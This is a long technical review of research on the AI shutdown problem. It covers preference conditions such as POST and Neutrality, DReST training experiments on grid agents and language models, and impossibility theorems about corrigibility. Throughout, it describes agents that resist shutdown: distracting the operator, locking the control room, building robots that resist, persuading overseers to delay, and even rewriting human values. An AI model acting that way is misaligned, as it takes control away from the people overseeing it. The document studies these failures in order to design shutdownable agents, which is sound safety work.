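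The agent has to ask before locking the control room, and this requirement provides most of the protection. The low-impact utility can include a measure of whether someone could shut the agent down within k steps, and Nayebi sets k to 1. When the operator is ten steps from the button, nobody could press it within one step whether or not the door is locked, so the measure doesn't register the lock. It also ignores how likely a press is, recording only whether one is possible. An agent could talk the operator out of pressing by telling only the reassuring part of the truth, and neither truthfulness nor this measure would count against it. Nayebi relies on the low-impact utility to block misleading truths, so the designer would have to add a measure that detects them.

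## Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

Nayebi's agent puts deference above its task, but it can still compare any two outcomes. Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to prefer one future over another only if shutdown comes at the same time in both.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls a whole possible life of the agent a trajectory and measures its length by the time until shutdown. Under his condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, an agent that wants paperclips and will be shut down at the third step would rather make five and then four than five and then two. But it has no preference between either of these trajectories and one that ends a step earlier or lasts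 a century. Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks X and sometimes Y.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent may lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap. Thornley defines a sweetening of an option as anything the agent prefers to it, and a souring as anything it likes less. If the agent is indifferent, every sweetening or souring creates a preference, whereas if it has a preferential gap, at least one does not. For example, someone indifferent between two identical banknotes will take whichever comes with an extra cent, but someone torn between two careers will usually still be torn if one of the salaries rises by a dollar.

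Utility indifference depends on a tie that a small change in value would break, so the agent has to recompute its compensation whenever its prospects change. A POST agent needs no compensation because it has no preference between a short trajectory worth 0 and a long one worth 10, or even 10,000.

A gap doesn't determine how the agent behaves under uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell's two subagents also have gaps between outcomes with and without a press, but if the interventions were removed, they could still agree to move presses from one shift to another. Thornley therefore needs further conditions on choices between gambles.

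### Choosing between uncertain lengths

An agent with no preference between short and long trajectories would choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown if resisting guaranteed a long trajectory and allowing guaranteed a short one. But Thornley argues that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of exactly zero, because no evidence could then raise that probability, and the agent would accept a bet against that length on any terms. Resisting and allowing therefore lead to the same possible lengths, with different probabilities. Thornley calls such options same-length lotteries, and POST agents can have preferences between them.

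He works out these preferences using a principle about when an agent should give something up to shift probabilities. Suppose a customer in an ice cream shop gets a free cone, and a spinning wheel decides the flavor. If the customer has no preference between any of the flavors, they should refuse an offer to bias the wheel for a dollar. Similarly, a POST agent has no preference between different lengths, so it shouldn't give anything up to shift probability between them.

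The resulting condition, Neutrality, applies to same-length lotteries X and Y. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y given each possible length, and prefers X given at least one of them, it always chooses X over Y. In earlier work, Thornley called a similar condition timestep dominance. X timestep-dominates Y if X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's given shutdown at each time, and higher given shutdown at some time.

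He illustrates this with a paperclip maker that sees humans preparing to shut it down.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists. A neutral agent allows the shutdown, because resisting costs it a paperclip whether the shutdown comes early or late.

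### Dominance in the running example

In the running example, a press gives a short trajectory and no press a long one.

| Action | Long trajectory | Short trajectory | Chance of a press after the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | −20 | 0.9 |
| Wind down | 6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Distract the operator | 9 | −20 | 0.1 |

Dominance does not depend on the last column. Continuing scores one point more than distracting the operator on a long trajectory and the same on a short one, so it dominates distracting, and the agent never distracts the operator. Continuing scores higher than winding down on a long trajectory but lower on a short one, so neither dominates the other.

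The operator's walk changes only the last column, so it doesn't affect which options dominate others. Thornley assumes that the agent chooses at random among the options it doesn't rank below any other available option. If the agent followed only Neutrality, it would continue in some shifts and wind down in others, whether or not anyone was coming.

### When resisting costs nothing

An agent with no preference about when it is shut down can be relied on to leave the shutdown button alone only if resisting shutdown would set back its other goals. Thornley thinks it almost always would, since an agent that makes paperclips can't use the same time and energy for both resistance and paperclips. But the agent might build its factory on top of the button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley recommends having several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that the agent is very unlikely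 to block them all by chance.

The case is harder when surviving an attempt at resistance is evidence of the agent's own power. Suppose that resisting yields nothing before an early shutdown but 10 paperclips before a late one, because an agent that resists successfully is probably good at other things too. Allowing shutdown still yields 1 or 3, so it no longer dominates resisting, and the agent may resist. Thornley replies that succeeding with little effort would be even better evidence of power. In his figures, a feeble attempt yields 0 or 11 paperclips, so it dominates a serious one. But the feeble attempt raises the chance of a late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001. He also expects agents to know more about their own power than about whether humans will let them carry on, which makes evidence that humans will do so more important.

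There is less assurance about the successors an agent might create. In the discussion of a later experiment, *Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), the answer to a question about subagents was that POST alone guarantees nothing. An agent will create a subagent if doing so looks good given each possible trajectory length. Thornley's reassurance is that exact copies would also be neutral, and that copying is much easier than training a capable successor with different preferences.

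Thornley also has to explain why an agent that doesn't mind being shut down would avoid being run over. He defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a wrecked robot that never receives the signal is on a long trajectory with a bad outcome. In his example, a robot certain to be shut down at step 5 can wait for traffic to clear and score 3 points, or cross immediately with an even chance of 4 points or none. Crossing immediately scores 2 points on average, so the robot waits.

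### Neutrality+

Neutrality leaves too many choices open for an agent to be useful, so Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Let X and Y be same-length lotteries with a finite set I of possible lengths. Let X_i be what X gives on condition that the length is i, and let u_i be the agent's utility function for trajectories of that length. If

Σ over i in I of u_i(X_i) > Σ over i in I of u_i(Y_i),

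the agent always chooses X. An ordinary maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the action in question. These probabilities are missing from the sum, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

The sum makes sense only if a point on a short trajectory is comparable with a point on a long one. Thornley compares them with a test he calls the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The test starts with a gamble that has an even chance of producing a short or a long trajectory. One version of the gamble improves the short trajectory, and another makes a different improvement to the long one. If the agent is indifferent between the two versions, the two improvements count equally. Trainers can produce this indifference by teaching the agent to choose between the versions at random, but always to choose either one if they make it slightly better.

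The proof can use winding down and continuing as its X and Y. If the two lengths are weighted equally, winding down scores 6 + 0 = 6 and continuing scores 10 − 20 = −10.

1. Take a gamble with an even chance of each length, worth 5 on a long trajectory and 0 on a short one. Winding down dominates it.
2. Move 5 points from the short trajectory to the long one, which makes the gamble worth 10 and −5. By the yardstick, the agent is indifferent to the move.
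3. The new gamble dominates continuing, which is worth 10 and −20.

If the agent's preferences are transitive, it must prefer winding down to continuing. The same argument applies whenever one sum is larger than the other. Besides transitivity, Thornley assumes only a weakened form of the standard independence axiom, under which an agent that is indifferent between two gambles stays indifferent when they become parts of larger ones.

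### What Neutrality+ does with a warning

With equal weights, distracting the operator scores −11, so the agent winds down in every shift, like the causally indifferent agent in *Human Control*. But Thornley notes that by choosing other exchange rates, the trainers can make the agent act as if it had any fixed distribution over lengths. With a press weight of 0.1, for example, it always continues.

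The operator's walk doesn't change any of this. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that they can't change their chance of dying at each moment. Such a person would still invest for the future and wouldn't bother to resist death. But the comparison fails when there is a warning. A person who could do nothing about a fatal illness might still put their affairs in order after the diagnosis, whereas the agent's press weight stays at the value its trainers set.

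Thornley briefly discusses preparation in a footnote, where he objects that the agents Armstrong and Holtman propose have no incentive to stay able to respond to a shutdown command, and that they make long-term investments even when an early shutdown is very likely. A neutral agent is less open to the first objection because it would give up points to make a mid-task halt less harmful, as the Taylor and Olah agent would.

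The advantage for investments is smaller than the footnote suggests. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. If a dollar counts equally whether or not the agent is shut down before the next step, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. The chance of an early shutdown in the example is 1%, but if it were 99%, the scores would be the same and the agent would still invest, for an average return of 3 cents.

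Thornley does discuss the opposite fault, that the agent provokes shutdowns. Suppose the agent can earn $1 legally, with a 1% chance of an early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of one. If it survives, it earns a further $100 either way. The agent steals because stealing yields a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early, although its average return is then $3 instead of $100. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but points out that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. If they lower the value it places on the theft from 2 to 0, the legal action is better in both cases.

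The same remedy would make the agent in the running example respond to the sign. Suppose its trainers give it a press weight of 0.1 and subtract 5 points whenever it continues or distracts the operator after seeing a walk. Continuing after a walk is then worth 5 without a press and −25 with one, and distracting is worth 4 and −25. Winding down is still worth 6 and 0, so it dominates both. The agent therefore winds down when it sees a walk and continues when it doesn't, as its trainers wanted.

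With the same penalty, Hudson's transformed agent would have given up 0.4 of a point to lock the control room before the shift, whereas the neutral agent would give up nothing. Neutrality+ conditions on trajectory length, and most short trajectories include a walk, after which the agent will have wound down. It averages about 9.96 points without a press and −2 with one, so it values the shift at 0.9 × 9.96 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.76. Locking the room would reduce that value to 7. But the designers have to know in advance which signs to penalize, and an unfamiliar warning would have no effect.

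### Commitments made in advance

Even without the penalty, a neutral agent with a press weight of 0.1 would want to follow the sign if it could commit before the shift. It expects to work through every walk, which makes the shift worth 7 points. A routine that wound its work down automatically would raise that to 8.76, so the agent would give up as much as 1.76 points to install it. Once the operator was walking, however, the agent would give up as much as 1.6 points to remove the routine. Armstrong's updating agent has the opposite conflict, because it follows the sign but would give up points beforehand to avoid doing so.

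Conditioning on length also brings back the problem of managing the news. In an example Thornley adapts from *Corrigibility*, an agent expects to earn $2, and a coin flip decides whether it can earn $3 more. After a good result, humans will probably shut it down before it can collect. If the agent does nothing, its average earnings are $2 given an early shutdown and $2.50 given a late one. It could instead build a robot before the flip that resists shutdown only after a good result. The robot would leave the average for early shutdown at $2 and raise the average for late shutdown to about $3.33, so the agent builds it.

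Thornley doesn't expect this to cause much trouble. After the coin has landed, the agent won't resist, because resisting would only use resources to shift probability between shutdown times. To resist, it would have to bind itself or another machine in advance, which also takes resources. A robot that cost $1 would lower the two averages to $1 and $2.33, so the agent wouldn't build it. It would pay at most about 42 cents. If a commitment is cheap enough, the agent will choose the cheapest version and spend nothing on hiding it, so people will probably notice.

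These safeguards make it harder for an agent to bind itself, so it is less likely to build the resisting robot but also less likely to install the useful routine that winds down at the sign. Retraining the agent to follow the sign doesn't remove the incentive to manage the news either. In the running example, the retrained agent would give up about 0.2 of a point before the shift for a lock that kept the button from working unless an operator had walked to it, because every press would then come in a shift the agent had prepared for.

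### Training agents to choose lengths at random

To train an agent to satisfy POST, designers have to make it choose unpredictably between lengths but reliably within each length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward for this purpose, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent runs through the same environment many times. In run i, it receives

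λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

for collecting a coin of value c. Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at the length it has chosen.

The exponent compares how often the agent has chosen this length with how often it would have done so by choosing evenly. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first two runs. In the third run, another long trajectory multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short one multiplies it by about 1.11. Because the agent can't tell the runs apart, it can't alternate between lengths, so it does best by choosing each length half the time. Dividing by m removes the usual advantage of a longer life, because collecting everything available earns the same basic reward at either length.

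The 2025 study tested the reward on simple agents that learned a separate table entry for each situation in a small grid. Thornley reports that the method worked there. Cullen and colleagues later tested it on neural networks and in grids the agents hadn't seen in training. Each grid contains walls, coins of different values, and a button that delays shutdown. In one example, the agent has two steps, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on the button, it gets a third step and can reach a coin worth 4. The ideal agent presses the button half the time and always collects the most valuable coin it can reach in the steps it has.

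They score this behavior with two measures:

- Usefulness is the average fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, relative to the length it chose.
- Neutrality is −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the agent's probability of choosing length l. With two lengths it runs from 0, if the agent always chooses the same one, to 1, if it chooses them equally often.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and A2C. On new grids, DReST agents scored 0.74 for usefulness with both methods, and for neutrality they scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. An agent that chose one of two lengths four times in five would score 0.72 for neutrality. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored close to zero for neutrality. They were more useful than the DReST agents on the training grids, but on new grids the DReST agents were 11% more useful with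 PPO and 18% more useful with A2C. Cullen and colleagues had not expected the DReST agents to be more useful on new grids, and suggest that choosing at random keeps agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

They also fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written problems. Each problem offered a good and a bad short trajectory, and a good and a bad long one. They tested the models on 500 problems from new kinds of tasks. In another 500 problems, the models could make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so always raised the overall expected score but lowered the score for each trajectory length, so an ordinary maximizer would do it and a neutral agent would not.

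| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Problems where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The second set of problems is more informative because the models had trained only on choices between guaranteed outcomes. As Thornley's argument predicts, learning to choose randomly between lengths made them less likely to give something up for a later shutdown. But Neutrality requires that probability to be zero. Cullen and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the models. If they had sampled answers, the trained Qwen would still have influenced its shutdown in about three out of ten problems.

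In control problems where a later shutdown also came with a better score at each length, the trained Qwen correctly favored the later shutdown. Llama tended to avoid it even then, so it seems to have partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to postpone shutdown. It did so 91% of the time before training and 47% after.

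These tests measure whether a model will give something up to change when it is shut down, not whether it prepares for shutdown. An agent that learned Neutrality+ perfectly would pass all of them and still ignore an operator walking towards the shutdown button.

### The tax-dodger objection

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares a POST agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that they have no reason to pay, since they will be better off with the money whether or not they are jailed. This reasoning is flawed because paying makes jail less likely. A POST agent likewise considers each possible lifespan separately and ignores how its own actions affect how long it lives.

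Thornley had anticipated this with a similar case, in which a shady character asks a driver for $10 to protect a parked car. The driver would rather keep the $10 whether or not the windshield gets broken, but refusing makes a broken windshield much more likely. This is a reason to pay because the driver prefers losing $10 to having a broken windshield. A POST agent has no similar preference for a long life with two paperclips over a short life with one, so its reasoning is sound by its own preferences. Its designers, however, may well have that preference.

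The June 2026 paper objects to this difference on practical grounds. In its version of the grid, an agent can live for two steps or press a button and live for five. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins, while an ideal DReST agent presses it only half the time. The loss grows without limit as designers put more coins within reach of the longer life, but the usefulness score stays perfect because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length of life. The paper calls this loss a safety tax and argues that designers should find out how serious shutdown resistance is before they decide to accept it.

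Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from the ordinary sense of usefulness. They chose it because an agent that always took the longer life would have a preference between lengths, and more advanced agents with that preference might resist shutdown. They plan to measure ordinary usefulness in later experiments.

Thornley's account of uncertain lengths also addresses part of the complaint. An agent in the real world never chooses between a guaranteed two steps and a guaranteed five, so it won't choose at random between them. It will act as if it couldn't change how long it has. In the running example, the agent loses nothing by declining to distract the operator, since nobody wants it to do that, but it does lose points by ignoring the walk. Compared with the wanted policy, the agent with a press weight of 0.1 loses 1.76 points a shift by always continuing, and the agent that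 gives both lengths equal importance loses 3.36 by always winding down.

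## A proof that full use of evidence and full indifference conflict

Most of the agents described so far that refuse to give anything up to influence a shutdown also ignore signs that one is coming. The agent with the plain switch between utilities does use these signs, but it then distracts the operator. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, showed that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. An agent that met two seemingly reasonable conditions in every situation would have circular preferences, meaning that it would prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and so on back to the first.

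### The two conditions

Let U be a utility function that scores outcomes both with and without a press. Each condition compares two actions, A and B.

- Sane pure bets: if P(press | A) = P(press | B) and E[U | A] > E[U | B], the agent prefers A.
- Weak indifference: if E[U | A, press] > E[U | B, press] and E[U | A, no press] > E[U | B, no press], the agent prefers A.

Sane pure bets requires the agent to use its evidence. When two actions leave the same chance of a press, the agent should weigh the press and no-press cases by their actual probabilities. In the running example, the chance of a press after the sign is 0.9 whether the agent continues or winds down. Winding down is worth 0.6 and continuing is worth −17, so the agent has to wind down.

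Weak indifference forbids an agent from giving up utility to change the probability of a press. If B is worse than A both with and without a press, B can have the higher average only because it makes the better case more likely, so choosing B for that reason would break this rule. Suppose that distracting the operator made a mid-task halt slightly worse, at −21 points instead of −20. Distracting the operator would then be worse than continuing in both cases, and the agent would have to reject it, although it averages 6 points and continuing averages −17.

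These three actions cause no conflict, because an agent can prefer winding down to continuing, and continuing to distraction, as its designers want. The conflict arises only with a fourth action.

### The courier

In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war and exactly one of them will win. An agent can profit by betting on the winner, but its designers want it to be indifferent to who wins. It places a bet by sending a courier with a letter to someone in one of the two countries. The courier will try to talk the local king into surrendering, and he is so persuasive that whichever country he visits wins only one time in ten. He also charges 0.1 for carrying a bet against the country he is visiting.

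In the table, the first letter of each action is the courier's destination and the second is the country the agent bets on.

| Action | Chance that Northland wins | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| SN | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

With Northland's victory in place of a press, the conditions settle four comparisons:

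1. The agent prefers NS to NN by sane pure bets. Northland has a 0.1 chance either way, and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
2. It prefers SS to NS by weak indifference. SS pays 0 instead of −0.1 if Northland wins, and 1 instead of 0.9 if Southland wins.
3. It prefers SN to SS by sane pure bets. Northland has a 0.9 chance either way, and 0.8 is again more than 0.1.
4. It prefers NN to SN by weak indifference. NN pays 1 instead of 0.9 if Northland wins, and 0 instead of −0.1 if Southland wins.

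So the agent prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN. Whenever it has a good bet, it wants to save the fee by sending the courier to the country it has bet on. That makes the bet bad, so it wants to change the bet, and then it again wants to save the fee.

Audere shows that the same can happen with any utility function that gives different scores to at least two outcomes. The proof holds whether or not the agent maximizes anything, so in this respect it is broader than the result in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which covers agents that maximize a single reward added up over time.

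### The same circle with a shutdown button

A commenter under the post applied the example to shutdown. Northland's victory stands for no shutdown, and Southland's for shutdown. Sending the courier to Northland stands for acting in a way that looks dangerous, after which people shut the agent down nine times in ten. Sending him to Southland stands for looking safe, which lowers the chance to one in ten. A bet on Northland is building factories and laboratories that are useful only if the agent keeps running, and a bet on Southland is conservative work that can stop at any moment. The fee is the effort of making harmless work look dangerous, or of showing people that the factories are safe. The commenter didn't expect real utilities to be this neat.

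In this version, SN is the sensible choice for an ordinary developer. The agent builds the factories, shows that they are safe, and averages 0.8. Weak indifference rules this out because skipping the explanation would save 0.1 whether or not a shutdown came. The condition applies equally to reassuring people honestly and to distracting them.

The running example produces a circle too, with one invented addition. Suppose the agent can wind down openly instead of quietly. This is slightly easier, so it is worth 6.1 without a press and 0.1 with one, and the operator who sees it usually turns back, which leaves a 0.1 chance of a press. The agent then prefers:

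- quiet winding down to continuing, by sane pure bets (0.6 against −17)
- continuing to distracting the operator, by weak indifference
- distracting the operator to open winding down, by sane pure bets (6.0 against 5.5)
- open winding down to quiet winding down, by weak indifference

Designers would want to remove the third preference. Distraction looks better than winding down openly only because the agent's interference has made a press unlikely.

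### Objections to the conditions

The same commenter gave a more drastic case against sane pure bets. An AI must improve human intelligence with nanomedicine, and it scores higher the sooner it succeeds. It could run careful studies, show people the results, and extend the treatment with their cooperation. Or it could release a virus that makes people more intelligent and rewrites their values so they love the AI and never want to shut it down. Either way, there is almost no chance that anyone presses the shutdown button. The virus works sooner, so an agent that satisfies sane pure bets prefers it.

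The condition fails here because it depends only on the overall probability of a press. A chance near zero may mean that people are content, or that they have lost the ability to object. The earlier windfall example is a less violent case of the same fault. When the agent reversed the operators' judgment about when to press, half of all shifts still ended in a press, but the average payoff in shifts without one rose from 5.2 to 14.8. If every press is worth the same, the overall average rises by 4.8 points, so sane pure bets requires the agent to reverse the operators' judgment even if it loses 4 points by doing so. Weak indifference doesn't rule this out, since leaving the operators alone isn't better in both cases.

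Other commenters doubted weak indifference. One pointed out that a shutdown can be evidence of low utility, in which case the agent ought to care about it. Another thought that a corrigible agent should want to be shut down if its users want that, rather than be indifferent. The reply was that such an agent also has a reason to influence what its users want. It might do this by being helpful, or by letting them continue to falsely believe that it is.

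Benavoli and colleagues agree with the second commenter. Their agent has to prefer whatever the human wants about shutdown, so it isn't indifferent at all, and weak indifference is no longer the right test. Instead, the designer has to make sure the agent can't gain by changing what the human wants.

Audere defends weak indifference by deriving it from a condition that sounds closer to ordinary indifference. If A and B have the same expected utility given a press, and the same given no press, an indifferent agent should be indifferent between them, because they can differ only in how likely a press is. Now suppose A is better than B in both cases, and let C be an action with A's payoffs and B's chance of a press. The agent prefers C to B by sane pure bets and is indifferent between A and C, so if its preferences are transitive, it prefers A to B.

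A commenter asked how to construct C. A particular situation may offer no such action, and the agent may never face a choice among four actions like the courier's. The proof shows that a rule required to work in every possible situation must fail in at least one. It does not show whether the failures occur in situations that matter.

### What an agent can give up

An agent could keep both conditions and accept circular preferences, but then anyone who controls its options can lead it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. In the courier example, it would give up 0.05 for each of the four swaps, because it counts each one as an improvement of at least 0.1. After four swaps, it holds the bet it started with and has lost 0.2.

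Randomizing helps in this example. A commenter noticed that NS and SN tie for the highest average and proposed choosing between them by a coin toss. The toss is worth 0.8 whichever country wins, and it violates neither condition. No action or mixture can yield more than 0.8 in both cases, because none averages more than 0.8. However, the agent's preferences among the four original actions remain circular. The commenter was also less sure what should happen if the two best averages differed slightly.

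Giving up completeness, the requirement that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them, doesn't by itself avoid the conflict. The proof uses only the four preferences that form the circle, and the conditions impose all four. An agent with preferential gaps avoids the circle only if it has a gap where a condition requires a preference. Thornley's Neutrality implies weak indifference but creates such a gap, because it leaves the agent without a preference between continuing and winding down where sane pure bets requires one.

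Another commenter proposed removing the circle by weakening sane pure bets so that the agent compares payoffs only in the case where it stays switched on. But the reply pointed out that the agent would then bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will switch it off. This didn't trouble the commenter, who didn't want an AI making contingency plans to secure good outcomes for itself after the shutdown button is pressed. However, winding down is also such a contingency plan, and it mostly benefits the people near the machinery.

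The other designs also fail one of the two conditions. The plain switch fails weak indifference, and utility indifference fails sane pure bets, which is why its agent takes bad bets. In Audere's version, the bet is sealed in a container that nobody opens for 364 days, so it can't affect the shutdown.

Audere suggests looking for agents that break one of the conditions in clear, limited ways, with a bound on the damage. A fixed press weight can come close. The following check is this reference's own. Let p₀ be the probability of a press if the agent took some default action, given everything it has observed, and let the agent score each action A by

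p₀ × E[U | A, press] + (1 − p₀) × E[U | A, no press].

- If A is better than B in both cases, its score is higher, so weak indifference always holds.
- The scores are ordinary numbers, so the preferences can't run in a circle.
- If A and B both leave the chance of a press at p₀, their scores are their true expected utilities, so sane pure bets holds between them.

Sane pure bets can therefore fail only between actions that move the probability away from the default. In the running example with the fourth action, the default after the sign is to continue, so p₀ is 0.9. Open winding down scores 0.7, quiet winding down scores 0.6, continuing scores −17 and distraction scores −18. With these scores, the agent drops the one preference its designers wanted to remove and keeps the other three.

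The error for a single action is the change in the probability of a press multiplied by the difference between the action's two payoffs. If no action moves the probability by more than δ, and the two payoffs never differ by more than R, the agent's choice is at most 2δR worse than the best available. This bound is weak when δ is large. In the shutdown version of the courier example, suppose the default is to look safe, so that p₀ is 0.1. Building factories without explaining them scores 0.9, and building them with an explanation scores 0.8. The agent therefore builds them without explaining, people shut it down nine times in ten, and its average payoff is 0.1.

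The result also depends on conditioning. The conditional version still lets the agent manage the news, and at the default probability it would reverse the operators' judgment about windfalls, as the sane pure bets condition requires. If the designer sets the button by intervention to prevent this, the condition can fail even when nothing moves the probability. For example, before the shift, the updating agent accepted a losing bet on the operator's walk even though the bet had no effect on the button.

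The path-specific agent avoids both mistakes because it keeps each press, together with whatever accompanies it, as it would have been under the default. It makes sensible bets as long as its actions don't change any individual press. This condition is stricter than leaving the overall probability of a press unchanged, and it is a better test of whether people still control the button.

### Thornley's three theorems

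Audere starts from two conditions that designers might want an agent to meet. Thornley proves that an agent tends to interfere with its shutdown button if it meets certain other conditions, which a competent agent would probably meet anyway.

The first theorem concerns a state with three available actions. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions change the chance of a press and nothing else about the future. The theorem says that an agent that prefers its prospects without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent that prefers its prospects with a press will reliably try to cause one. It needs six assumptions:

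- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available. (A lottery assigns probabilities to possible trajectories.)
- Backward Induction: the agent thinks at least one step ahead, and evaluates an action by what it predicts it will then choose or get.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't care in itself whether it tried to manipulate the button.
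- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between two prospects that the agent finds equally good makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

The agent's prospects after a press are equally good whichever of the three actions it took, and the same holds for its prospects after no press. The actions therefore amount to gambles on the same two prospects at different odds. By Better Chances, the agent chooses the action most likely to lead to the prospect it prefers. The proof doesn't apply to agents with a fixed press weight, because they don't evaluate each action using that action's own odds of a press.

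An agent with no preference between the two prospects would avoid this result, but the second theorem shows that such a lack of preference is rare. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Under these assumptions, if the agent has no preference between X and Y, then it prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover from zero to five facts on either a short trajectory or a long one, and for a given length it always prefers to discover more. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them, so it has a preference about when it is shut down in at least 30.

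The third theorem shows that we can't rely on interference being too great a sacrifice for the agent. It assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness, Transitivity and Pareto Indifference (the agent cares only about its utility at each step and the time of the shutdown). It also assumes that the agent is patient enough to sometimes accept less now for more later. The argument compares a life that continues with the same life cut short by a press of the shutdown button.

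- If the agent prefers the longer life, it also prefers a version of it with less utility early on and enough extra later. It therefore accepts an early loss to avoid the press.
- If it prefers the shorter life, it accepts an early loss to bring the press about, by the same reasoning in reverse.
- If it is indifferent, it does both.

Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and considers being shut down at the second step equivalent to discovering nothing in that step. It will then give up all 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second. Patience helps make an agent useful, but a more patient agent would give up more to prevent the shutdown.

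Thornley uses the theorems to guide the search for a solution. For each assumption, a designer can ask whether it is feasible to train a useful agent that violates it, and whether violating it would help keep the agent shutdownable. On a first look, no assumption clearly passed both tests. The natural candidate is to train the agent to dislike manipulating its shutdown button, but that dislike might be too narrow or too weak. An agent trained not to block people's access to the button might still build a decoy or dissuade people with misleading arguments, and its dislike might not stop it when an unusually good opportunity comes along. Impatience would make the agent less willing to make sacrifices in order to interfere, but also less useful. Thornley chose to give up Completeness. This blocks the second and third theorems, but Audere's circle remains until one of the two conditions is dropped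 too.

### Whether the demand is too strict

In Thornley's first theorem, no human asks the agent to shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds a step to his model in which a human may request a shutdown before the agent acts. The paper illustrates how a request can change preferences with a dog that wants to eat something it found on a walk, but prefers to drop it once its owner tells it to. An agent that hears a shutdown request should think it more likely both that the button will be pressed and that carrying on would end very badly. Many agents would then want to be shut down. An agent that respects human wishes would also care whether it had tried to block the button after a request, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

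This request is a precursor, and the paper's agent treats it as evidence, as the agent in the off-switch game does. The argument therefore has the same limits, and fails if the agent has a sign error in its reward or thinks its operators are nervous. The paper replies that anyone who expects agents to be so confused, or so unconcerned about what people want, has to defend that assumption. Thornley's theorem also still applies after the update, and predicts that the agent will then try to cause the press, which the usual definition of the problem forbids.

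The paper changes the definition. It asks for an agent that:

1. shuts down in circumstances C when someone requests it
2. doesn't try to prevent shutdown requests in circumstances C
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently

The agent may encourage a request. In the paper, C covers circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, because the paper examines arguments that AI poses an existential risk.

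Allowing the agent to encourage shutdown is enough to break Audere's circle of preferences. The second requirement then becomes half of weak indifference, under which the agent prefers A to B if A is better in both cases and also makes a press more likely. In the courier example, the agent no longer has to prefer SS to NS, because SS is better in both cases but makes a press less likely. The other three preferences give a consistent ranking with NS at the top.

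But the remaining half is still too strong to combine with sane pure bets in full, as another small calculation shows. Take two actions:

- X leaves a 0.9 chance of a press and is worth −19 with a press and 21 without, so it averages −15.
- Y leaves a 0.1 chance of a press and is worth −20 with a press and 20 without, so it averages 16.

X is better in both cases and makes a press more likely, so the agent prefers X to Y. By sane pure bets, it ranks any action with a 0.9 chance of a press and an average payoff above −15 higher than X, and it ranks Y higher than any action with a 0.1 chance of a press and an average payoff below 16. If its preferences are transitive, it would rather average −14 and probably be shut down than average 15 and probably keep working. Larger payoffs for X and Y widen this gap without limit. An agent that met both conditions everywhere would seek shutdown however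 much payoff it lost. A designer who uses the new definition therefore still has to relax sane pure bets.

Limiting the demand to C makes that result less absurd, since people facing a catastrophe would accept almost any other loss to get a shutdown. But it leaves many shutdowns outside C unprotected. A mid-task halt that loses 20 points is not an existential catastrophe, so the new definition would let the agent distract the operator during an ordinary shift. The agent also has to behave differently inside C and outside it, but an agent with a mistaken goal may recognize later than anyone else that it is inside.

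## Trained agents: learning from interruptions and responding to shutdown requests

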